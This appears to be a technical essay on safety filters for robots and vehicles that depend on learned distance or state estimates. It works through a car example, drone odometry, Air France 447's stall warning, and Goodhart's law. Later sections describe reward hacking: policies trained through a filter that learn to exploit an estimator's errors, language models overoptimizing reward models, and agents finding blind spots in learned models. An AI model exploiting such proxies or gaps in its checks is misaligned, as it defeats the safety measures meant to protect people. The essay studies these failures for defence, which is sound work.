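A filter's corrections can be much more abrupt than ordinary driving. In the car example, the filter takes over at about 6 m, when the car is doing 5 m/s. The speed limit is then falling by 5 m/s every second, about half the acceleration of free fall, which is hard braking in a real car. The cautious test controller may never have braked this hard, even at distances where it collected plenty of images.

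Suppose the network estimates distance from how far below the centre of the image the wall meets the ground. The camera is 1.2 m above the road and the wall is 5 m away, so the base of the wall lies 13.5° below the horizontal. If braking tips the camera down by 2°, the base appears only 11.5° below the centre of the image, which for a level camera would correspond to a distance of 5.9 m. The 0.9 m error is more than four times the filter's 0.2 m margin, and the filter allows 4.7 m/s when the true distance permits only 4 m/s.

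Real distance estimators have this problem. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) estimates the distance to the car ahead from the size of the characters on its licence plate. It reports that a 2° change in camera pitch can cause errors above 10% at typical following distances. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) also lists cornering as a cause, so swerving can have a similar effect. Both systems correct for the camera's angle, using lane markings where they can, so engineers can manage the effect if they anticipate it.

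Many drones track their movement with visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with motion-sensor readings. The software has to see a landmark from different positions to locate it. Sanlan, Altunkaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *TANGO-VIO* that when a drone hovers or turns on the spot, its viewpoint changes too little for the software to do this well.

Collision filters can cause these motions. In *SIGN* (2025), a drone's safety layer tended to reduce forward speed and increase turning speed, and sometimes made the drone swing from side to side. Its correction rate was 12.7%. In simulated flights in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a filter intervened in 13.06% of control steps. Interventions in cluttered spaces are too common for testers to treat as rare exceptions.

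A drone's motion can greatly affect its position estimate. Sanlan and colleagues simulated a drone that climbed while flying forwards and then stopped. Its odometry lost every landmark, and the typical position error was 53.88% of the distance flown, or about 100 m over a 189 m flight. When they added a filter that adjusted the drone's velocity to keep its viewpoint changing, the error fell to 0.28%, but the flight lengthened to about 285 m. In this strict form, the filter also prevented the drone from stopping at its destination. A collision filter would stop the drone if there were a wall ahead, so keeping the viewpoint changing can conflict with avoiding collisions.

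The climb was an extreme case, and the planned route caused the trouble, not a collision filter. The landmarks became harder to locate as the drone gained height, even before it slowed down. Other researchers have developed estimators that detect hovering and keep older images until the drone moves again. *Perception-aware receding horizon trajectory planning for multicopters with visual-inertial odometry* (2022) reports a less extreme comparison from a forest test. A planner that accounted for the camera's requirements reduced the standard deviation of the position estimate by 25.6%, while the drone flew only 5.56% slower.

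Fast manoeuvres also blur the images. *CUAHN-VIO* (2022) found that at high speed, the number of visual features often dropped sharply while its neural network output higher uncertainty. *CNN-based Ego-Motion Estimation for Fast MAV Maneuvers* (2021) notes that an earlier study of a learned motion estimator had focused on flight at about 0.5 m/s, with no motion blur in the training images. A drone using that estimator could leave the validated region just by speeding up.

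High speed alone doesn't have to make an estimator fail. *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (2017) reported only about 2 m of drift over more than 100 m, on a flight that exceeded 15 m/s. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) demonstrated flight at up to 30 m/s with a thermal camera, using image tracking and sensor processing designed for blur and vibration. These are good results, but they cover motions that the developers prepared for, which may not include a safety filter's emergency swerve.

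A turn can also take an obstacle out of view. In *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone's filter used only the obstacles its sensor could currently detect, and the calculated value of h became large once an obstacle left the field of view. Obstacles that suddenly appear or disappear can make the filter's commands jerky, which adds to the unusual motion.

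No published experiment seems to have measured the complete sequence, from a collision filter's intervention to a worse estimate in the same filter. The separate steps are plausible and partly measured, but the size of their combined effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it in a motion-capture room by comparing the estimation error during interventions with the error at other times.

### Policies trained with a filter

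In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers can add a safety filter after training or train the policy with one in place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that filtering during training makes exploration safer, but that the policy may come to rely on the filter.

Suppose the car's policy is rewarded for covering ground quickly. Without a filter, it has to learn to brake, because crashes reduce its reward. If a filter does the braking, the policy can command 5 m/s all the time. The car then enters the strip below 3 m on every run, because that is the fastest behaviour the filter allows.

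Experiments suggest that policies come to depend on their filters. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with a filter did well while the filter was active and markedly worse without it. A policy that also had a safety term in its reward performed consistently well, so this dependence is not inevitable.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to cross the other's line without falling, colliding or leaving the field. With a filter active during training, the robots developed feints and abrupt stop-and-turn manoeuvres noticeably earlier than with other methods. The researchers attribute this to the filter braking or steadying the robot when it got into danger, so that training could focus on winning.

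Adding the same filter to policies trained without one improved safety by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, partly because these policies kept selecting unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. The policy trained with the filter learned to avoid unnecessary interruptions. Training with a filter can therefore reduce sudden interventions and encourage bolder play.

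The bolder robot also changed its opponent's behaviour. When it attacked, a human defender's peak acceleration averaged 5.83 m/s², compared with 3.17 m/s² against the next most demanding robot. There were only ten trials per method, but they illustrate how a new policy can create unfamiliar situations by changing how people react.

These experiments did not test a learned estimator. The filter received the exact state in simulation, and in the real games it received positions from trackers attached to the robot and the human. Wu and colleagues leave filters that use camera images for future work.

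No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 in which they trained a task policy through a filter that uses a learned estimate. In the closest systems, researchers added the filter only after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Omni-IGN* with a drone navigation policy and a safety layer that uses distances estimated by a neural network. Zhang and colleagues did it with a filter that used a depth camera.

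Related work trains the filter itself inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot will observe next. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data did not show the robot entering a failure region. When the robot headed there, the model predicted that the robot would jump back to a safe place, so the filter overestimated how safe the robot was. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how a model may represent a safe state and an unsafe one identically, which forces the filter to treat them the same way. These findings concern the filter's training, but a task policy trained through such a filter could learn to exploit the same errors.

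Existing advice would widen the range of states the system visits. Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach, and recommends training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. This is sensible if the filter judges every state correctly, but if it relies on a camera network tested only beyond 3 m, a more permissive filter also lets the policy enter more untested states.

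The effect of training would depend on the simulator and the reward. If the simulator reproduces the network's errors and the reward penalizes actual collisions, the policy should learn to avoid places where bad estimates cause crashes. If the simulated filter uses exact distances, training gives the policy no reason to avoid those places, and it learns to use the whole safe set, including the strip below 3 m. If the simulator includes the errors but the reward depends only on speed, the policy may learn to favour places where the network overestimates the distance, because the filter lets the car go faster there.

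## Why does the filter give no warning?

When the car comes within 3 m of the wall, the filter keeps calculating a speed limit from the estimated distance and finding a command that meets its condition. The software has no fault, and the filter meets the theorem's requirements for it. But the theorem also depends on the accuracy of the estimated distance, which the filter cannot check.

### A guarantee with two ifs

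Under the MR-CBF theorem, the system stays safe if the estimation error is within ε throughout the safe set, and if every command meets the measurement-robust condition.

The filter can enforce the second "if" because that condition contains only the estimate, the margin and some constants. It cannot check the first "if", which concerns the estimation error x̂ − x, because it has no access to the true state x.

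If the error exceeds ε, the certificate lapses, although the system may stay safe, as the simulated Segway did. The lapse depends on conditions outside the software, so nothing in the filter's code responds to it.

Because Dean and colleagues worked in simulation, they were able to plot h for each run at both the true state and the estimated state. The standard filter's failure appears where the true-state curve drops below zero. A robot in operation can compute h only at the estimated state.

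Newer designs have the same structure. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) constructs a set for the estimate and proves that whenever the estimate is in that set, the true state is in the safe set. The filter then only has to keep the estimate in its set. But any such proof needs a bound on the error between the estimate and the true state. If that bound is wrong, the estimate can stay in its set while the true state leaves the safe set.

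The R-CBF's fallback to a bigger set doesn't provide a warning either, even in a version described by Rober and colleagues that tunes its own terms during operation. The filter can't report which of the two sets applies, because that depends on the error.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general problem with verified systems. The guarantee is void when an assumption fails, and it is hard to tell during operation whether one has. The paper proposes a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and then combines these estimates. If safety needs two independent assumptions, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. In tests on a simple car problem and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations. An ordinary CBF filter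 does not include such a monitor, and the monitor would still have to infer the hidden quantity from observations.

### The car's last three seconds

Suppose the car's network estimates distance exactly down to 3 m. Closer than that, it overestimates by 0.3 × (3 − d), which is 30 cm at 2 m and 60 cm at 1 m. The nominal controller always outputs 5 m/s, more than the filter allows, so the filter sets the speed throughout. Its rule is still v ≤ d̂ − 1.2, with the margin of 0.2 m. The car starts 5 m from the wall.

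Down to 3 m, the speed is d − 1.2. The distance therefore follows

d = 1.2 + 3.8·e^(−t)

and reaches 3 m after ln(3.8/1.8) = 0.75 seconds. From there on, the estimate is

d̂ = d + 0.3 × (3 − d) = 0.9 + 0.7d

Putting this into the filter's rule gives a speed of 0.7d − 0.3, which reaches zero at 0.43 m and not at 1.2 m. If s is the time since the car passed 3 m,

d = 0.43 + 2.57·e^(−0.7s)

The car reaches the 1 m limit when s = ln(4.5)/0.7 = 2.15 seconds, or 2.9 seconds after the start.

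| Time | True distance | Estimated distance | Speed | True distance to the 1 m limit | Distance to the limit according to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 5.00 m | 3.80 m/s | 4.00 m | 4.00 m |
| 0.75 s | 3.00 m | 3.00 m | 1.80 m/s | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 1.18 s | 2.33 m | 2.53 m | 1.33 m/s | 1.33 m | 1.53 m |
| 1.45 s | 2.00 m | 2.30 m | 1.10 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.30 m |
| 2.00 s | 1.50 m | 1.95 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.95 m |
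| 2.90 s | 1.00 m | 1.60 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.00 m | 0.60 m |
| Eventually | 0.43 m | 1.20 m | 0.00 m/s | −0.57 m | 0.20 m |

The premise fails at 2.33 m, where the error reaches 0.2 m. From that point the car drives faster than d − 1, the limit that the original CBF condition sets at the true distance. The car crosses the 1 m line 1.7 seconds later, while the filter still computes a margin of 0.6 m. The filter's value for h never goes below 0.2, and every command meets the filter's condition.

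With a perfect network, the car would also end up with an estimated distance of 1.2 m and 0.2 m to spare, so the last line of the log would be identical. Before that, the faulty run looks slightly safer. After 2.9 seconds, the faulty network estimates that the car is 1.6 m from the wall, while a perfect network would estimate 1.41 m.

The 30% is arbitrary. With an overestimate of 0.5 × (3 − d), the car would hit the wall at 0.3 m/s while the filter reported a margin of half a metre.

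The error in this example starts small and grows, so the margin is sufficient at first. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the same problem in another type of filter, which calculates in advance the set of states from which failure is unavoidable and intervenes at the edge of that set. The true state may already be inside the set when the filter intervenes, and a margin that covers the error at one moment may not cover it later. The paper therefore proposes a filter that predicts how the estimator's error and reported uncertainty will develop. This filter also assumes that the reported uncertainty describes the error correctly, which nobody has checked for the car below 3 m.

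### Comparing the estimate with the motion

The log does contain a clue, because below 3 m the estimated distance shrinks at only 70% of the speed the filter commands. As the car covers the 2 m between 3 m and 1 m, the estimate falls by only 1.4 m.

Engineers look for such discrepancies with a residual test. The residual is the measurement minus the value a motion model predicted for it. *Tightly Coupled GNSS/INS Integration with Robust Sequential Kalman Filter* uses a version for satellite navigation that divides the residual by its expected standard deviation and reports a fault if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the engineers will accept.

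Suppose the car's camera takes ten images a second and the residual normally has a standard deviation of 5 cm. A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds, which is too often to be practical. A rate of one in 100,000 would mean one about every three hours, but it requires a threshold of 4.4 standard deviations, or 22 cm.

Just inside 3 m, the car moves about 17 cm between images and the estimate falls by about 12 cm. The 5 cm residual is far below the threshold and shrinks as the car slows. A test that compares each image only with the previous one would almost certainly miss the error.

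A longer comparison would work. If the software starts from the estimate at 3 m and subtracts the distance the car has driven since, the discrepancy equals the whole estimation error. The discrepancy passes 22 cm when the car is about 2.26 m from the wall, 1.7 seconds before it crosses the line. By then the error is slightly over the margin, but the car still has plenty of time to stop.

Predictions from speed alone drift, so a Kalman filter keeps correcting them with the network's estimates. If the software moves its prediction halfway towards each new estimate, the residual in this example peaks at about 8 cm, ignoring noise. Each correction transfers some of the network's error into the prediction, so the test largely compares the network's new estimates with its earlier ones.

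If the speed comes from the same camera, the error is completely hidden. Software that calculates speed from how quickly the estimated distance shrinks will get 70% of the true speed, so the prediction will match the next estimate exactly and the residual will be zero.

A residual test would also miss a constant error. If the network overestimated every distance by half a metre, the estimate would still shrink at the right speed, and the car would stop 0.7 m from the wall. In another Segway simulation by Dean and colleagues, a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured tilt was enough to make the Segway leave the safe set under the standard filter. A residual test would be more likely to detect that offset, because a Segway's tilt affects how it accelerates, whereas the car moves in the same way at any distance from the wall.

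Real systems can take a long time to detect a drift. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reviews methods for detecting fake satellite signals that shift a vehicle's calculated position. One earlier method took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 m/s, by which time the position would have been 75 m off. Another took three minutes. These delays don't carry over to the car, because the paper proposes a far more sensitive test that uses the phase of the radio signal, and because satellite positioning is noisier than a camera at close range. But the car has only about two seconds between 3 m and the limit.

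A large residual doesn't reveal its cause, either. If a brake were dragging, the car would move more slowly than commanded, so an accurate estimate would also shrink too slowly. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, which is about ships, warns that residual tests become unreliable when errors in the motion model look like sensor faults.

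More sensors help identify faults. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) compares the outputs of different perception components, and in its example the method can identify a faulty component only if no other is faulty. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) proves that the ability to identify faults depends on how much the components' information overlaps and how well the tests use that overlap. Combining tests from several moments can improve this ability and never reduces it. In the car, comparing the camera with the wheels could show that something was wrong, and adding a laser rangefinder could show which of the two was wrong.

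### Two states, one image

Some errors are invisible to any test that checks one measurement at a time. Suppose the wall has a painted marker, and the network estimates distance from the marker's size in the image. If a different wall has the same marker at half the size, that marker looks the same from 2 m away as the normal one does from 4 m away.

Any check that uses only a single image must give the same result for two identical images. It therefore raises an alarm either in both places, including the one where the estimate is correct, or in neither. Learned scores that flag unfamiliar images have the same limitation, because the engineers thoroughly tested the image from 4 m. The estimate is 4 m in both places, so the filter allows 2.8 m/s where the true distance permits only 1 m/s.

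The MR-CBF theorem excludes such pairs by assumption, but *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) deals with them. Its filter must work when an attacker has corrupted some sensors, so it searches for a command that meets the CBF condition at every state that might be the true one. The car would have to drive slowly enough for a distance of 2 m whenever the image fits both 2 m and 4 m. It would also approach normal walls this slowly, and the engineers would have to know that half-size markers exist.

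The two cases differ when the car moves. As it approaches the half-size marker, the estimated distance shrinks at twice the commanded speed. A residual test could detect this mismatch if the speed came from the wheels.

### What slack variables hide

A filter without a permitted command at least produces an error message, because its optimization problem has no solution. The relaxed filters that engineers use to avoid this contain a slack variable, δ, the amount by which the filter misses its condition. In the form that Dean and colleagues give, the car's filter would solve

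minimize ½(v − 5)² + pδ², subject to v ≤ d̂ − 1.2 + δ

where 5 m/s is the requested speed and p sets the penalty. The slack also keeps the commands smooth, and engineers can analyse its effect on safety if δ stays small.

The solver uses some slack δ whenever the filter restrains the controller, not only in emergencies, because a little slack always brings the speed closer to the requested 5 m/s. The optimal δ is the requested speed minus the strict limit, divided by 1 + 2p. With p = 20, the car stops when the estimate is 1.075 m. The strict limit there is −0.125 m/s, and a slack of 0.125 m/s raises the permitted speed to zero.

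The slack does no harm when the estimates are accurate. The car stops at 1.075 m, still outside the 1 m line, so the relaxed filter would pass a test under those conditions. With the faulty network, an estimate of 1.075 m corresponds to a true distance of 0.25 m. The car is now 18 cm closer to the wall than it would be without the slack, but the filter still computes a margin of 7.5 cm.

Recording δ would show how far the filter has relaxed its condition, but it would not expose the wrong estimate, because the solver calculates δ from that estimate. A heavier penalty reduces the extra intrusion (to less than half a centimetre with p = 1,000) but leaves the original 57 cm. Removing the slack wouldn't produce an error message here either, because the estimate never falls below 1.2 m and a permitted command always exists.

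### The stall warning on Air France 447

In June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots were flying it by hand, not through a safety filter, but one of its safety functions went silent when the aircraft left the range that function was designed for. BEA, the French accident investigator, describes this in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

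An A330's flight computers normally act much like a safety filter. They limit the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wings, so that the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. On this flight, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Because the probes were redundant, the computers could detect that the measured speeds were inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without this protection, but the crew received no message that inconsistent speeds were the cause.

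The stall warning remained, but it depends on the measured angle of attack. The software treats that angle as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and the designers wanted to prevent false warnings.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Its angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and it was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning stopped because the measured speeds were so low that the software rejected the angle-of-attack readings. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right direction, the readings became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions the pilot then pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped again.

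The crew had not responded to the warning during those 54 seconds, and BEA lists many factors in the accident besides the silence, including a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning stopped. The investigators concluded that its later stops and starts may have made the situation much harder for him to understand, but that it was doubtless already too late to recover.

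The A330's software classified its input as invalid and could have signaled this separately to the crew. The car's filter can't do the same, because the distance it receives is plausible and isn't classified as invalid. BEA recommended that the European regulator review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and suggested a warning that always stays on might be better.

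## Is this a case of extremal Goodhart?

The engineers want the car to be safe at its true distance from the wall. As a proxy, the filter checks whether the car would be safe at its estimated distance. The proxy matches true safety in the tests but not where the new controller drives. This resembles Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

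The comparison matters for testing because a fault that affects 1% of test cases could affect nearly all real ones if something pushes the system toward the estimator's blind spots. Otherwise, the fault should affect about 1% of real cases.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider an optimizer that pursues a goal through a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. They sort the possible failures into four categories that Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2017.

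In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. The options that score highest tend to have noise in their favor, so they turn out worse than they look. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer's action breaks the link between proxy and goal. Someone might use a model of wind speeds to place windmills and build so many that they slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks the link, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

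Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection for the proxy pushes "the state distribution into a region where old relationships no longer hold". Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two forms. In model insufficiency, the proxy relies on a simplified relationship that is roughly right in the observed region but wrong outside it, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In a change of regime, the relationship is different in the new region. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it can handle.

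Both could happen to the car's network. Suppose again that it estimates distance from where the wall meets the ground, using a camera 1.2 m above the road whose view extends to 30° below the horizontal. The base of the wall stays in the picture until the car is 2.1 m away. Between 3 m and 2.1 m, the geometry is the same as in the test images, so an error there would be model insufficiency. Closer than 2.1 m, the base of the wall is out of view and the network must use some other cue, which is a change of regime.

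### Matching the terms

| Extremal Goodhart | Safety filter | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safety at the true state | Staying at least 1 m from the wall |
| Proxy | The filter's condition at the estimated state | v ≤ d̂ − 1.2 |
| Pressure | Maximizing the task's reward within the filter's limits | Covering ground quickly |
| New region | States without validation | 1 m to 3 m from the wall |

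The proxy works within the validated region because the filter's margin covers the estimator's error there. Optimizing the reward then moves the car towards the wall, into a region where nobody has shown that the margin covers the error.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe a similar failure in language models, where a network trained to predict human preferences fails on text unlike its training data. They too classify this as extremal Goodhart.

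### A hundred routes

For example, a delivery robot has to cross a warehouse, and its safety check accepts a route if the estimated clearance (the smallest gap between the robot and any obstacle) is at least 0.5 m. A hundred routes pass. Engineers have tested the estimator on scenes like those along 99 of them, where its error is at most 0.1 m. The remaining route goes past a glass partition, and none of the test images contain glass. Its estimated clearance is 0.6 m, but its true clearance is 0.1 m.

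Routes that pass closer to obstacles are shorter, and the planner receives a higher reward for shorter routes. For simplicity, suppose this reward equals 1 minus the true clearance in metres. The planner has access to each route's length but not its true clearance.

A familiar route that passes the check has a true clearance of at least 0.4 m, so its reward is at most 0.6. The glass route's reward is 0.9. If the planner samples routes at random, with repeats allowed, and picks the one with the highest reward, it picks the glass route whenever the sample includes it.

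| Routes drawn | Probability of choosing the glass route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Every row uses the same estimator and safety check, and only the amount of search differs. An engineer who checked routes at random would find the estimator accurate on 99% of them, but a planner that compares 500 routes almost always picks one of the 1% where the estimator is inaccurate.

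The familiar routes cause a smaller problem. The planner prefers tight routes, and the tightest familiar routes that pass are the ones whose clearance the estimator overestimates. They can fall short of the required 0.5 m by up to 0.1 m. This is a regressional loss, whereas the glass route's 0.4 m shortfall is an extremal one.

A margin fixes only the regressional part. If the check requires an estimated clearance of 0.6 m, every familiar route that passes has at least 0.5 m of true clearance, but the glass route still passes. The margin may even make the planner more likely to choose it. If 50 familiar routes fail the stricter check, the glass route is one of 50 left, and a planner that draws ten routes will choose it 18% of the time instead of 10%.

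The outcome also depends on what the planner maximizes. If the reward were unrelated to clearance, the planner would on average be no more likely to choose the glass route than any other, so the probability of choosing it would stay at about 1% however many routes the planner compared. If the planner maximized estimated clearance, it would choose the glass route only when no other estimate exceeded 0.6 m, so comparing more routes would probably lead it to a wide, safe one.

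### A filter only has to pass the test

The comparison with extremal Goodhart is problematic because the optimizer in the usual account of Goodhart's law maximizes the proxy, whereas a safety filter only requires the proxy to reach a threshold. The system gains nothing by exceeding that threshold.

High values of the car's proxy, the estimated distance to the wall, are safe because the network works well far from the wall. If the engineers tightened the filter to keep the car at an estimated distance of at least 3 m, the car would stay in the tested range, whereas a stricter threshold makes matters worse in a standard case of extremal Goodhart. The car's proxy is extreme only in the sense that it falls below the values in the test data.

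Manheim and Garrabrant's definition allows for this. In their formal model, the optimizer sets a threshold and permits every state whose proxy value reaches it, much as a filter does. They add that restrictions follow similar dynamics, and that selection pressure can take other forms, such as making some states more likely than others. In constrained control, the system uses the reward to choose among the options the proxy permits, so the pressure has to come from the reward.

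This pressure often leads to the edge of what the constraint allows. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies optimizers that had to satisfy a constraint learned from data. In two of its simulated benchmarks, 64% and 70% of the optimizer's choices lay exactly on the constraint's boundary, where any error in the constraint matters most.

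### Drift without optimization

A system can also leave the validated region when nothing is being optimized. The car's faster controller commands 5 m/s and enters the untested strip without comparing options or responding to a reward. This is closed-loop distribution shift, but hardly a case of Goodhart's law.

Even extra caution can cause such a shift. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested filters that hand control to a learned safe policy when they detect danger. A stricter threshold makes the filter hand over sooner, which should make the system safer, but safety did not improve steadily in the results. The paper suggests two likely reasons. The test had only 50 trials, and a threshold different from the one used in data collection can put the safe policy in unfamiliar states, where its outputs may be unpredictable and sometimes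 unsafe.

The distinction between drift and optimization is not always sharp. The 5 m/s controller does not optimize, but if the engineers chose it because it was the fastest of ten candidates, they ran a small version of the route search by hand.

### The filter's braking and the policy's training

Some failures fit the other categories better. When the filter brakes hard and tips the camera forward, the network can overestimate even distances that the engineers tested thoroughly. This looks like causal Goodhart, because the filter's own action changes how the images relate to distance, much as the windmills changed the wind. But the category depends on whether the engineers count the camera's angle as part of the state. If they do, the car has entered a combination of angle and distance that they never tested, and the failure looks extremal again.

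A policy trained with the filter in place may be closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category, which includes cases where an agent with its own goal causes an extremal failure of someone else's proxy. If the policy is rewarded only for speed in a simulator that includes the network's errors, it may learn to favour places where the network overestimates the distance. Gao and colleagues define the category more narrowly, requiring the policy to actively manipulate the proxy. In 2022, they thought their language models were not capable enough to do this.

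The car's policy falls somewhere between these two definitions. It can learn by trial and error which approaches let it go faster, even if it has no representation of the filter. This is plausible because *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems exploiting their environments, includes agents that found blind spots in a learned generative model. It adds that newer foundation models often give an optimizer more sophisticated ways to do this.

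To test whether a policy has learned to exploit the network's errors, engineers could train a second policy in a simulator with exact distances. If the first policy spends much more time than the second in places where the network overestimates distance, it probably has.

### Disputes about the categories

The taxonomy causes some of the difficulty. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. Taller people are on average better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best player. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected for it, and selection has not made it worse. On this view, the 0.1 m loss on the familiar routes is ordinary measurement error, and only the glass route is a case of Goodhart's law.

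The post also calls the adversarial category too broad. It notes that the taxonomy defines some categories by statistics and the adversarial one by agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post's author has largely accepted this problem as unavoidable. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already called the adversarial category less clear than the others. He also argued that every multi-agent failure is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, the trained policy's exploitation of the network could be both adversarial and extremal.

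Later authors have used the same names for different things. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a failure extremal if, past some threshold, more optimization makes the true outcome worse. This can happen without the system moving to an unfamiliar region. The paper calls a failure regressional if a correlation in the training data weakens under optimization, which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal.

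For someone testing a filter, whether anything selects for the untested states matters more than whether the problem is called extremal Goodhart. A large number of representative drives gives a fair estimate of how often the state estimator fails if the controller is fixed. If a planner or learning policy is used instead, the failure rate can rise far above that estimate as the search improves.

### Formal results about rewards

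Since 2022, researchers have proved several theorems about Goodhart's law. Most compare a true reward with a proxy reward that an agent maximizes, so they apply to a safety filter only by analogy.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that when an agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. A constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, so no useful proxy is completely safe to maximize.

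Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can rise at first and then fall. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to the direction through that solid that increases it fastest.

Suppose a robot divides its time between shelf A, shelf B and waiting. Time at A counts for 2 in the proxy and time at B counts for 1, but the true values are 1 at A and 2 at B. Waiting is worth nothing. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to replace waiting with time at A. Once the robot has no waiting time left, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing time at B with time at A.

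| Stage | Time at A | Time at B | Waiting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No waiting left | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The true reward doubles and then drops when the robot reaches a boundary and has to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments on small simulated problems. A rule that stopped the optimization early prevented the drop every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the problem. The rule also needs an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward.

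This mechanism doesn't need an unfamiliar region, because the shelves have the same values throughout. The geometry can include constraints, since a limit on how often the robot may visit A would add another flat face. But the analysis assumes every face is a real boundary. A filter with a faulty estimator puts a face in the wrong place, which the theorems don't cover.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the importance of unfamiliar states more clearly. It assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing base policy encounters. In one simulation, automated cars share a road with human drivers, and average speed is a good proxy for short journeys while everyone drives normally. Automated cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps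 waited indefinitely.

Their Theorem 5.1 limits how much can go wrong:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the new policy's visit frequencies differ from the base policy's.

Suppose the cautious controller spends 0.1% of its time within 3 m of the wall, and a new policy spends 20% of its time there but otherwise behaves the same. χ² is then about 40. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy must rise by more than 2.7 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. If the cautious controller never goes within 3 m, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, just as no test data support the filter's certificate in the untested strip.

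The theorem is about rewards, and adding a constraint does not remove the underlying problem. Laidlaw and colleagues write that constraints can stop an agent from misusing a flawed reward, but that designers then have difficulty specifying the constraints correctly.

### How large the errors can get

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. It considers only the options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. The outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, very large values are extremely rare and the proxy loses its usefulness very slowly. If it follows a power law, they are more common, so the options with the highest scores may be mostly those with enormous discrepancies, and the proxy can become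 negatively correlated with the goal.

An ordinary correlation is a poor guide to this danger. By one rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14% of options but no smaller share. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

For an estimator, the discrepancy is its error. In the validated region, the error can't exceed the margin, so enormous errors don't occur. Outside that region, the error has no known bound.

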